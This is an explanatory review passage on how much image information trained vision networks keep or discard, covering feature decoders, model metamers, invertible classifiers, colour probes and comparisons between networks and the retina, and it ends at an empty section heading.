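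These figures imply that, without registers, the error in overall colour is about 8 per cent of the total, and that registers remove somewhat less than half of it. This refines the claim that frozen features lack colour and texture. DINOv2's final patch tokens preserve a picture's overall colour fairly well, and most of the error is in local variation.

Registers may make some information easier to use without being its only source. A linear probe predicted a picture's average colour better from patches and registers (R² = 0.66, where 1 is perfect) than from patches alone (0.57), but adding the registers hardly improved its predictions of finer variation. The team also trained a small network to predict the registers from the patches. The decoder worked best with the real registers, but it worked better with the predicted ones than with the training set's average register values, so the patches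 must contain some of the same information.

### How much the decoder fills in

All the decoders in these studies learned from photographs, and most were trained with an adversarial loss, which rewards realism. Some of the detail in their reconstructions may therefore reflect what photographs typically look like rather than information in the features. For example, if the features indicate only that a patch shows grass, a decoder can fill it with realistic blades whose positions don't match those in the original image.

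The decoder clearly invents texture in reconstructions from the last layer. Their typical pixel error is 25 to 29 grey levels, yet as a set they are statistically close to real photographs. Sharp texture that doesn't match the original must come from the decoder. Picking one plausible picture at random scores 3 dB lower than the best average guess, as with the bar of unknown position. Even if this loss applied in full to the last layer of DINOv3-L and not at all to the sum of 23 layers, correcting for it would raise the last layer's score only from 18.93 to about 22 dB. Invented texture therefore explains part of the gap to 27.03 dB, but not most of it.

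Comparing layers controls for what the decoders learn about photographs in general. Singh and colleagues used the same kind of decoder and the same training photographs for every K, so the 8 dB improvement has to come from the features. The same reasoning applies to Drexlin's decoders with and without registers, unless the extra tokens help merely by giving the decoder more room for its calculations. In a separate test, Drexlin's team added five tokens that were the same for every image. This lowered the rFID on the 100-class subset by 0.03, compared with 0.23 for real registers in the main comparison on that subset. The advantage also remained with larger decoders, in a version of the test that added the class token to the registers.

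Another way to test the decoder is to change its input and keep its weights fixed. Drexlin and colleagues altered the colour and saturation of photographs, computed registers from the altered versions and combined these registers with patch tokens from the originals. The average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards that of the altered photograph. In a further test, the team gave the decoder complete patch tokens with registers from various sources and scored the results with DISTS, a learned measure of differences in structure and texture.

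| Registers supplied to the decoder | DISTS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|
| from the same image | 0.104 |
| predicted from the patches | 0.112 |
| average of the training set | 0.129 |
| predicted for a different image | 0.133 |

If the decoder filled in colours and textures only from what it learned in training, it would score the same in every row. Registers predicted for another image gave even worse scores than average registers, so the decoder uses the registers' contents even when they are wrong.

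Photographs from outside the training set make it harder for a decoder to succeed by remembering typical pictures. Drexlin and colleagues tested their ImageNet-trained decoders on Places365, a collection of scenes, and on NINCO, which shows objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Reconstructions from DINOv2's patch tokens had a PSNR of 19.19 dB on Places365 and 19.95 dB on NINCO, compared with 19.49 dB on ImageNet. The decoders therefore don't depend on having learned the ImageNet classes. But the new pictures are still photographs, with the same smooth surfaces and sharp borders, so this test can't measure how much of the reconstruction comes from the decoder having learned regularities that all photographs share.

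Onoo's inversions come closest to removing that contribution, because the search used no model trained on photographs. They support the claim that lower and middle layers preserve the main structure of an image. Inversion tolerated less damage in the deepest layers, and the evidence for detail there depends more on trained decoders.

Text and faces are hard for a decoder to reconstruct, since a small error in a letter or an eye is easy to notice and a plausible guess is often wrong. Liu and colleagues report that SVG, an earlier representation autoencoder, reconstructed its test images with a PSNR of 21.87 dB, keeping their colours but badly distorting text, faces, symbols and grid patterns. Singh and colleagues improved their own reconstructions of such images by training the decoder on additional images, including pictures of text, without changing the encoder. Some of the earlier distortions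 were therefore failures of the decoder. The features may already have contained the shapes of the letters, or the decoder may have become better at guessing letters from partial evidence. Testing the decoder on images of random strings and checking each letter would help to distinguish these explanations.

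## What trained networks ignore or discard

A decoder returns one image for each set of features, but many other images might produce the same features. Researchers therefore also look for changes to an image that leave a layer's activity or the network's answer unchanged.

A unit that computes only the largest rise in brightness gives 40 for both [10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10] and [10, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10], so these two rows are metamers for that unit. The term comes from colour vision research, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Model metamers are images with different pixels that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer.

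### How to make a model metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to test whether networks ignore the same things as people. They recorded the activity A that a photograph produced in one layer. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels in 24,000 steps, without changing the network, to reduce

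‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the activity that the adjusted image produces. This is feature inversion without the penalty on unnatural images. The team left the penalty out because it makes the result look more natural even if the network would accept something stranger.

Later layers compute their activity from the matched layer, so they match too, and the network gives the same answer. Earlier layers don't have to match. The match is never exact, so the team kept a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and the activity it produced was much closer to the photograph's than chance would explain. They judged closeness by three measures and a comparison with a million random pairs of images.

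The photographs came from ImageNet, 25 for each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named 88.8 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. If a network ignores only what people also ignore when they recognise a bear, every metamer of a bear photograph should still look like a bear. The test is lenient because a metamer can look quite different from its photograph and still pass if people can name the object.

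The team tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's accuracy then fell from layer to layer and was close to chance in the last ones, although the networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

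This is compatible with the reconstructions by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who recovered colours and rough contours even from AlexNet's final output, because their decoder had learned from photographs. Out of all the images that fit the features, it tends to produce those that look like photographs, while Feather's search accepts any of them. Late features can therefore distinguish many photographs from one another but not a photograph from a certain kind of noise. When Feather's team added a smoothness penalty to the search on AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than photographs. Favouring smooth images in general evidently supplies only part of what a trained decoder adds.

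### Which changes to a network help

Training with labels might make late-layer metamers hard to recognise, since a classifier needs to preserve only what identifies the class. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four networks trained without labels to produce similar features for different crops or altered versions of the same photograph. Some had more recognisable metamers in the middle layers, but recognition was again close to chance in the final layers.

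Another possible cause is that many classifiers rely on texture more than people do. Training on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have misleading textures, makes networks depend more on shape, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise.

Adversarial training shows a network images with small pixel changes calculated to make it give the wrong answer, together with the correct labels. All five networks trained this way had more recognisable metamers than the standard networks, while training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. People still recognised metamers from their late layers less well than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were, so it was not the whole explanation for the improvement.

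A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports this. One begins with fixed Gabor filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and was trained with noise added to the filters' responses. The other blurs its signals before reducing their resolution. Without blurring, keeping every second pixel of a striped row with brightnesses 10, 50, 10, 50 gives 10, 10, the same result as a uniform row of brightness 10. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives 30, 30, which distinguishes the two rows. The two networks resisted adversarial changes about equally well, but the blurring network's metamers were much easier to recognise, mainly those from its middle layers. Adding filters modelled on early biological vision was therefore not enough to make a network ignore the same things people ignore.

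Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Since the networks all share the same task, much of what each one ignores is therefore peculiar to that network and not a result of the task. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

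The test can rule a network out as a model of human recognition, but passing it is only weak evidence that the network is a good model. A network that output the pixels unchanged would pass, because its metamers would be perfectly recognisable, but it could not recognise anything. Each person might also have metamers that other people don't share. Nobody can run Feather's search on a brain, because it requires access to all the connections and responses. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using feedback from human observers instead.

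### Scenes that people take for the original

In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) used DINOv2 to make metamers for people. Forty-five participants looked at a photograph until their eyes had rested on one to ten places. During a five-second pause, an image generator based on Stable Diffusion produced a new version of the scene from DINOv2's patch tokens for those places and tokens from a blurred copy of the whole photograph. The participant then saw either the new version or the original for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same as the first picture.

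Participants accepted 29.4 per cent of the generated scenes as the same. Accepted and rejected scenes had nearly identical distributions of PSNR, a measure of pixel agreement, so pixel agreement did not predict acceptance. DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, was a better predictor. But even a model that combined eight measures explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in responses.

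A follow-up with ten viewers tested the two sources of information separately and together. Viewers accepted 8.4 per cent of scenes generated only from the places they had looked at, 45.8 per cent of those generated only from the blurred copy, and 54.5 per cent of those generated from both. The system that used both had an acceptance rate of only 29.4 per cent in the main experiment. Raina and colleagues think that the obviously wrong scenes in the follow-up made viewers more lenient, so acceptance rates from different experiments aren't comparable.

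These scenes are metamers for people who have glanced at a picture and remember it for a few seconds. They may not be metamers for DINOv2, because the procedure didn't require the new scene to reproduce DINOv2's activity. The generator never recreated an original exactly, even from all the patch tokens. Raina and colleagues attribute this partly to detail missing from the tokens and partly to randomness in the generator, but their experiments don't separate the two.

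### Classifying without losing the picture

A network can name the object in a picture without discarding most of the picture, though Feather's results might suggest otherwise. The invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues classify about as well as ordinary networks and don't discard the picture before their final steps. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last layer of the fully reversible version has 7 × 7 × 3,072 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the image. Running the network backwards from this layer restored ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three in a million.

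The class becomes easier to read from the features with depth. On 100 ImageNet classes, linear classifiers improved from layer to layer, much as they did in an ordinary residual network. So did a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image. At the last layer, the 200 strongest components of the position-averaged features were enough for nearly full accuracy. The network concentrates class information in a few directions and retains everything else in the remaining ones.

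A network that loses nothing may still have near-metamers. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to a typical photograph move the network's features. Of the 150,528 independent directions in which one can change the pixels, the 1,000 most effective account for 80 per cent of the total squared effect and the 10,000 most effective for 97 per cent. The other 140,528 directions share 3 per cent. By these figures, a change in a typical one of them moves the features about 60 times less than an equal change in one of the top 1,000:

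√((0.80 / 1,000) / (0.03 / 140,528)) ≈ 61

A search for an image with nearly the same features could therefore change the picture considerably in the weak directions. All of Feather's metamers match only approximately, so they show which differences hardly affect a layer but don't prove that the layer has erased them.

### Different pictures with the same thousand scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an invertible network to find out what a classifier's answer depends on. Their network F turns an image into as many numbers as it has pixel values. The first 1,000, called z_s, are the scores for the ImageNet classes. The rest, called z_n, do not affect the answer. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19.

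The team took the scores from one photograph and the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

For example, suppose a network takes two pixels and computes their difference as the score and their sum as the unused number. The pixels 10, 50 have a difference of 40, and the pixels 100, 100 have a sum of 200. The only pair with that difference and that sum is 80, 120, which has the same score as the first pair and the same brightness as the second.

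With ImageNet photographs, the resulting image looked like the picture that had supplied the unused numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the other picture for all 1,000 classes. Replacing the object in a photograph can therefore leave the network's answer and confidence unchanged. ResNet152, an ordinary network, has no inverse, so the team searched for such images step by step. They found the same failure, though the scores matched only approximately.

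The team found the same kind of failure in an artificial task. They trained an invertible network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. Its accuracy was 100 per cent, but they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, did not make this mistake. The network had therefore preserved this information, but its answer didn't depend on it. The team attributed the failure to excessive invariance, not a lack of training data.

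Jacobsen and colleagues trace the failure to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Because the network is invertible, the information about the label y in the image x divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy rewards only what the scores reveal about the label, not what the unused numbers would add. Suppose every zebra in the training set has both stripes and the outline of a horse, and no other animal has either. A network that detects only stripes then classifies every zebra correctly, so the loss does not push it to use the outline. The same network would wrongly classify a sofa painted with stripes as a zebra.

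Their remedy adds a second classifier that predicts the label from z_n, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This forces the information about the class into z_s. The team proved that if z_n contains no information about the label in the training data, z_s preserves all of that information, even for altered images. The proof assumes that the alterations don't make z_n more informative and that z_n and z_s don't reveal more about the label together than they do separately.

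Training a network to withstand small pixel changes can make this kind of failure worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the classifier's answer. The six-pixel row suggests why. Removing the bar changes two pixels by 40, so a network trained to give the same answer whenever no pixel changes by more than 40 must give the same answer with and without the bar.

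Adversarial training can make a network both less tolerant of noise-like images and more tolerant of small, meaningful changes, so Feather's results need not contradict Jacobsen's. Feather found that adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers than standard ones, but started each search from noise and used whatever image the search reached. Jacobsen looked for small changes that affect the class.

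### What each training task rewards

A classifier's loss is indifferent to details that don't help with the label. Self-distillation goes further and rewards a network for giving the same output when someone crops a picture or changes its colours. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) derives the consequence for DINO. Let q and p be the network's outputs for two altered versions of a photograph, each a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss is

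−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

For a given q, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when p equals q. If q is (0.8, 0.2), the loss is 0.50 for an identical p and 0.59 for p = (0.6, 0.4). A perfectly trained network would therefore give the same output when an image's colour, contrast or crop changes.

This argument applies to the output that the loss compares, and only at a perfect minimum. Researchers usually work with other parts of the network, such as the patch tokens, which can still contain colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested this with linear probes. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and trained probes to choose among ten colours. They tested each probe on kinds of object absent from its training, so it could not rely on having memorised that bananas are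 yellow.

| Version of DINOv2 | Colour photographs, per cent correct | Grey photographs | Grey, with brightness evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 71.1 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| medium | 77.0 | 48.6 | 43.8 |
| large | 79.4 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| giant | 80.6 | 51.8 | 48.0 |

Always choosing the most common colour would give 14.0 per cent accuracy. For the medium version, removing the visible colour lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and evening out the brightness lowered it by another 5. DINOv2's features therefore contain the picture's colours, even though its training task rewards ignoring them. The scores come from each model's best layer, so they don't show how much colour information reaches the last layer. Drexlin's probe, which partly recovered a picture's average colour from the final patch tokens, suggests that some does.

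A probe that names the typical colour of a banana in a grey photograph more often than chance can't be reading it from the pixels. As a check, Chen and colleagues converted pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. Probes could not recover the blue but still found the typical colour more often than chance. The encoder has learned which shapes and textures go with which colours, so its features contain information about an object's typical colour even when the picture does not.

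Five encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and a masked autoencoder, passed this test, and their best layers differed only modestly. Probes identified objects less accurately from the masked autoencoder's features than from the others', and its colour signal weakened the most in the final layers. Its loss rewards pixel detail, and it had the best rFID of the encoders that Zheng and colleagues decoded. Predicting pixels thus preserves a picture's appearance without making information about objects as easy to extract.

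Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DecQ* that invariance training might explain why decoders recover so little detail from DINOv2's last layer. They left DINOv2 unchanged and added eight vectors that collect information from four of its earlier layers, which raised PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76 dB. The vectors had no direct access to the image, so the extra detail came from the earlier layers, as in Singh's experiments. This doesn't show that invariance training causes the loss. That would require a comparison with the same encoder trained without crops and colour changes.

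*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It modifies I-JEPA, which hides part of an image and trains a network to predict the hidden part's features. The new version, S-JEPA, predicts a range of possible features instead of a single guess. In CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, linear probes counted objects and estimated depth more accurately with S-JEPA than with I-JEPA at both network sizes tested. Even a modest change to the training objective can therefore affect which spatial details are easy to read from the features. The paper also states that methods based on invariance typically discard such details, but this comparison doesn't test that claim because both methods predict hidden parts.

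Networks keep some details that their training objectives don't reward. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that the similarity between two images' features depends partly on how the images were compressed and which cameras took them. These details can change which pictures an image search returns. Captions rarely mention the camera, so a network trained to match photographs with captions gains little from either keeping or removing such details.

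### Detail that goes missing in answers about images

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It typically combines an image encoder with a language model, connected by a small network called the interface, which converts the encoder's tokens into vectors that the language model can process. When an answer gets a detail wrong, the cause may be any of these parts or the preparation of the image. For example, shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to the 448 that an encoder accepts reduces a letter 20 pixels high to about 2 pixels, which makes it unreadable before it reaches the first layer.

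Colour shows how hard the other cases are to separate. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liang and colleagues in which vision-language models still had difficulty perceiving colour and reasoning about it. The best models have changed since then, so the result may not apply to them. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues, in which models filled in missing concepts with strongly associated ones. If a model calls a blue strawberry red, the answer alone doesn't show whether the encoder lost the blue or the language model relied on the association between strawberries and red.

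Probes at several points can narrow them down.

| Probe on the encoder's tokens | Probe on the image tokens inside the language model | Answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds the detail | finds the detail | wrong | the language model has the detail but doesn't use it |
| finds the detail | does not find it | wrong | the detail is lost, or becomes hard to read, after the encoder |
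| does not find it | finds the detail | right | the encoder contained the detail in a form the probe couldn't read |
| does not find it | does not find it | wrong | the encoder may have lost the detail |

The last row is uncertain because a linear probe can miss information that a decoder or a larger network could extract. Chen and colleagues found a version of the third pattern. Training a vision-language model can change its image encoder considerably, and in some models this made objects and their typical colours harder to read from the encoder alone. They became readable again after the interface or inside the language model. A poor probe score for the encoder therefore doesn't prove that the detail is missing. Probes on the original encoder also may not describe the version inside a vision-language model.

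However, typical colour is an imperfect test of this. A language model has learned from text that bananas are yellow, so once it has identified a banana, it can supply the colour itself. An unusually coloured object, such as a blue strawberry, would be a better test. If a probe could read "blue" from the image tokens inside the language model while the model answered "red", the colour information would have reached the language model without determining its answer. To confirm this, researchers would have to change the colour signal in those tokens and see whether the answer changed.

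## Where the comparison between retina and network holds and where it fails

In the visual system, centre-surround cells come first and oriented cells second, whereas most trained classifiers have oriented filters in their first layer. One possible reason is that an eye has to send its signal through a thin nerve and a network does not. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* by building a narrow layer into a classifier.

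### A classifier with an optic nerve

Their network has two parts. The first represents the retina and has two convolutional layers, one with 32 channels followed by one with 32, 4, 2 or 1, depending on the design. The output of the second layer represents the optic nerve. The second part represents the visual areas of the brain and has up to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two layers that combine all positions and classify the object. All filters are 9 pixels wide. The team trained both parts together to sort greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and trained ten networks of each design from different random weights.

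They found each unit's receptive field by calculating how a small change to each pixel of a blank image would alter the unit's response. For weak noise, this is equivalent to the random-noise method that physiologists use on real cells.

With 32 channels at the output of the retina part, the second layer had mostly oriented filters. With four channels or fewer, it had centre-surround filters, and oriented filters appeared one layer later, where the number of channels rises back to 32. This was the first single model to produce both kinds of filter at the right stages. It failed to do so only when the brain part had no convolutional layers, and then the filters varied from one training run to the next.

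The team checked the filters' shapes by presenting bars at every angle and dividing each unit's best response at its preferred angle by its best response at the perpendicular angle. A perfectly round filter gives a ratio of 1. In networks with one channel at the narrow layer, the ratio averaged 1.56 in that layer, 3.05 in the next and 2.57 in the one after. Random-noise filters average 1.97, so the narrow layer's filters were, on average, rounder than random ones.

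A plausible explanation is that a single channel with an oriented filter would miss much of the image. The −1, +1 filter, for example, gives zero everywhere along a horizontal edge. A round filter treats all directions alike, and the next layer can combine its responses into detectors for every angle. The trained networks did roughly this. Their oriented units took their input mainly from centre-surround units lined up along the preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the cortex.

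Two variations helped to identify the cause. In the first, Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer to represent the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays the retina's signal in mammals. This nucleus has about as many cells as the retina's output and also has centre-surround fields. Both narrow layers in the network developed centre-surround filters, and oriented filters again appeared only where the network widened. In the second variation, every unit in the narrow layer had its own weights, so the design no longer limited the number of cell types. Centre-surround filters still emerged, and the units fell into an ON group and an OFF group.

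The narrow layer is narrow only compared with the layers around it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each channel has 1,024 responses, so even a layer with one channel has one number for every pixel. A primate's optic nerve, by contrast, has about one axon for every hundred receptors. The experiment shows what a network learns when a narrow layer feeds a wide one, which is a weaker condition than the compression in a real optic nerve.

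### Near-copies and detectors from the same task

Changing the number of layers in the brain part changed what the retina part computed, even though the task stayed the same. With more layers, the signal at the narrow layer became closer to a linear function of the pixels, and a linear decoder rebuilt the image from it more accurately. With fewer layers, linear classifiers could separate the object classes more easily from that signal.

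Lindsey and colleagues explain this as a division of labour. If many layers follow the retina part, it can pass on as much of the picture as possible, and the later layers can extract the features. If few layers follow, the retina part has to start extracting features itself, which loses other detail. The same trade-off appeared between the channels of a single network with four channels at the narrow layer. The more linear a channel was, the less well it separated the classes.

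In the deepest networks with one channel, a linear model explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the retina part's output, so this output was close to a filtered copy of the picture. Yet it helped with recognition. The next layer separated the classes almost as well as a layer one step deeper in the network without a narrow layer. After the team replaced the retina part with its best linear approximation and retrained the rest, the next layer still separated the classes much better than the corresponding layer of the network without a narrow layer. Pictures of the output suggest that the useful operation was whitening.

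The experiment doesn't support a general rule that all deep classifiers keep near-copies of the input in their early layers because they have many layers to spare. Without the narrow layer, the signal was most linear when the brain part had one convolutional layer and became less linear with more layers. The evidence that ordinary networks preserve the picture in their early layers has to come from inversions and decoders.

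### Frogs, mice and primates

The result may reconcile Lettvin's account of the retina with Barlow's. Animals with little brain tissue for vision, such as frogs and salamanders, would need retinas that extract useful features directly, while primates, with a large visual cortex, could manage with retinas that mostly transmit the picture.

Counts of cell types fit this pattern to some extent. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse, W3, seems to act as an alarm for predators overhead. In primates, the most common is the midget cell, whose response is fairly close to linear. It makes up about half of all ganglion cells and over 95 per cent of those in the central retina.

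However, W3 cells, the most common type, make up only 13 per cent of the mouse's ganglion cells, so we can infer little about the rest from them. Primates also have many nonlinear cells, including the parasol cells. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these exceptions make it difficult to draw firm conclusions about species. They suggest recording complete populations of ganglion cells from several species while showing each species the same natural scenes.

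The shallow network is also a poor model of frog vision. It sorts still photographs into ten classes, while a frog has to catch moving prey. Training on still pictures couldn't produce a detector like the frog's convexity fibres, which respond to a small object only if it moves or has just stopped.

### Colour opponency

Many cells in the primate visual system fire more in response to some colours and less in response to others, which physiologists call colour opponency. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, trained Lindsey's network on colour photographs to see whether a narrow layer produces it. They counted a unit as colour-opponent if it responded more strongly to some hues, and more weakly to others, than to a black image. They applied the same rule to striped gratings to find spatially opponent units, a category that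 includes both centre-surround and oriented filters.

With a single channel at the narrow layer, nearly all units there showed both colour and spatial opponency. With wider layers, the types were spread more evenly through the network. The same team trained 2,490 networks for a larger study, *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020), which includes several controls. Networks with ordinary random weights had no opponent units, so the opponency came from training. Randomly shuffling the red, green and blue channels of the training images removed most of the colour opponency but left the spatial opponency.

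The first paper described the opponency as clearly red-green, which would match the textbook account of primate vision. The second found that the main contrast was between green and magenta. Magenta is full red and blue with no green, so a green-magenta unit compares the green channel of the image file with the other two. When Harris and colleagues shifted all hues in the training images by a quarter of the colour circle, the preferred colours moved to the nearest extremes of the red, green and blue channels. In macaques, the main colour axes of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus instead follow the cones' responses. The narrow layer therefore accounts for opponency in general, but the pairs of colours depend on how the input encodes colour.

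These findings extend only partly to larger images. On ImageNet, opponency declined quickly as the narrow layer widened, but the small networks reached only 5 to 20 per cent accuracy, so they may be a poor test. Networks that sorted larger photographs into six types of scene reached up to 80 per cent accuracy. They had many opponent units, but the types of unit differed clearly between layers only when the narrow layer had a single channel.

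The counting rule also has a weakness. Responses can't fall below zero after rectification, so a unit that gives zero for a black image counts as non-opponent whatever its filter looks like. This may explain why Harris and colleagues found mostly non-opponent units in the layer where Lindsey's team had found oriented filters.

### Networks fitted to recorded cells

Another way to compare retinas and networks is to train a network to predict the responses of real ganglion cells. The usual starting point is the linear-nonlinear model, which applies one filter to the stimulus and then rectifies the result. It predicts responses to simple stimuli such as uniform flicker fairly well, but responses to natural scenes poorly.

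McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, recorded ganglion cells of the tiger salamander, an amphibian like the frog. They showed the retina random noise and photographs that jittered to imitate eye movements. Their convolutional network applies eight filters that cover both space and 400 milliseconds of time, rectifies the results and combines them into 16 channels. A final layer predicts the firing rate of each cell. Using more than three layers brought no improvement.

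This network predicted responses to both kinds of stimulus much better than linear-nonlinear models did. It needed less data, even though it had about 150,000 parameters and the simpler model had about 4,000. After training on 25 minutes of recording, it predicted new responses better than a linear-nonlinear model fitted to the full 60 minutes. It also did better than the linear-nonlinear models when the team trained it on random noise and tested it on natural scenes, which suggests that it had captured something about the retina and not just about one set of stimuli.

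Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, tested whether multiplying inputs would improve such networks. An ordinary filter computes a weighted sum. Theirs also adds weighted products of pairs of inputs, which can come from different places and moments:

y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

For example, suppose a dot moves from one pixel to the next on a background of 0, and a unit multiplies the first pixel's earlier value by the second pixel's later value. The product is 1 for both a bright dot (1 × 1) and a dark dot (−1 × −1), and 0 for a dot that stays on either pixel. A rectified sum of the same two values with a bias of −1 would detect the bright dot but miss the dark one, so an ordinary network would need a second unit for the dark dot.

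The team put such filters in the first layer of two existing networks and tested them on 26 salamander cells. The scores are correlations between predicted and recorded responses.

| Model | Ordinary first layer | First layer with products |
|---|---|---|
| McIntosh and colleagues' network | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| A 2023 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The estimated limit is 0.80 because a cell's response varies even when the same stimulus is repeated. With products, the older network needed only 40 per cent of the recordings to reach 0.61. The increase from 0.72 to 0.75 is not large relative to the standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02, but Azeglio and colleagues report that it was systematic across cells.

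Adding products to the older network raised its score from 0.58 to 0.66 for 40 mouse cells that saw a checkerboard turn, shift and change size. The score improved markedly for two types of cell, one of which detects approaching objects. The rate at which the pattern grew or shrank also correlated more strongly with the new network's internal activity (0.72) than with the original's (0.32). A few layers of filters and rectification are thus enough to approximate both simple contrast cells and cells that detect particular events.

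A network that predicts a cell's responses well may still compute them differently. For example, a 2019 network fitted to retinal recordings reproduced the response to a missing flash. An analysis of its parts suggested that several types of bipolar cell with different timing cause this response, but Virgili and Marre note that later experiments traced it to an amacrine cell instead. The fitted networks were also trained on data from the retina, so their accuracy doesn't show whether a network trained to classify photographs would develop the same features.

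### Biological front ends and robustness

Some researchers build parts of the visual system, such as fixed centre-surround filters, into a classifier by hand and test whether it copes better with noise or other changes to the image. Another such part is divisive normalisation, which divides each unit's response by the activity of other units. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) cites work in which divisive normalisation made a network more robust to image corruptions.

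Pogoncheff and colleagues added several such parts to an early stage of ResNet50 and trained it on ImageNet. In the new stage, a quarter of the 3 by 3 convolutions also apply centre-surround filters with adjustable widths. The last one has separate weights at every position. A resampling step before the stage gives the middle of the image more space, as the primary visual cortex (V1) does. The team also designed a form of normalisation in which each channel mainly suppresses one distant channel:

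x′ = x / (1 + Σₖ pₖxₖ)

The weights pₖ add up to 1 and are largest for the distant channel. If a unit's response is 6 and the weighted activity of its competitors is 2, the result is 6/(1 + 2) = 2. If the competitors are inactive, the response stays at 6.

The modified network achieved the best overall V1 score at the time on Brain-Score, a public benchmark. The score combines how well a network's units predict recordings from macaque V1 with how closely 22 of their properties, such as preferred orientation and receptive field size, match those of real cells. Until then, the best V1 models had come from adversarial training and heavily altered training images. So training for robustness can make a network more like V1 even if its design isn't based on biology.

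A gain in robustness doesn't show that the biological design caused it. Feather compared two AlexNets, and the one with fixed V1-like filters and noise resisted adversarial changes about as well as the one that only blurred its signals. Using fixed Gabor filters also changes the shape of the first layer's filters little, since AlexNet learns similar ones anyway. The noise, the normalisation and the limits on what the filters can learn are larger departures from an ordinary network.

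### The narrow nerve and the wide layers

An ordinary network has nothing like an optic nerve, and its first layer often outputs at least as many values as the image contains. Lindsey's experiment indicates that this difference can determine whether centre-surround or oriented filters come first.

A retina has to compress the image because it has few axons. The last layer of DINOv3-L has spare capacity, so the same constraint can't explain why detail is missing or hard to recover there.

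### Time and adaptation to light

Ganglion cells respond to a changing scene, and many stop firing when it stops changing. A network trained on single photographs receives no motion, so it can't learn to tell leftward from rightward movement. Its lack of direction-selective units results from its input and isn't evidence that it works more like a camera than a retina does. Only networks that receive video, like the one fitted to salamander cells, allow a fair comparison of direction selectivity.

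Time also affects which cell types efficient coding predicts. Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018), in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, analysed how a linear model with several cell types should encode natural movies. When the model had to preserve the movie under a penalty on total firing, its cell types developed properties of primate midget and parasol cells. Some of the retina's separate channels may therefore serve to transmit the scene with less firing, rather than to detect particular objects.

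The retina's adaptation to light removes information that a network can keep. Suppose a cell divides the light at each point by the average light. If two surfaces send 10 and 50 units of light to the eye, the average is 30 and the outputs are 0.33 and 1.67. Under a lamp ten times as bright, the surfaces send 100 and 500 units, but the outputs are the same. The outputs therefore carry information about the surfaces but not about the lamp's brightness. A convolution followed by rectification makes no such adjustment, so it passes on overall brightness unless its filters cancel it.

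Networks can learn to adapt if they have a memory. McIntosh and colleagues added a layer that takes the previous ten seconds into account. After training on retinal responses, its output adjusted over a few seconds when the contrast changed. Such adaptation changes how the signal represents absolute brightness and contrast much more than how it represents shapes.

### Noise, spikes and energy

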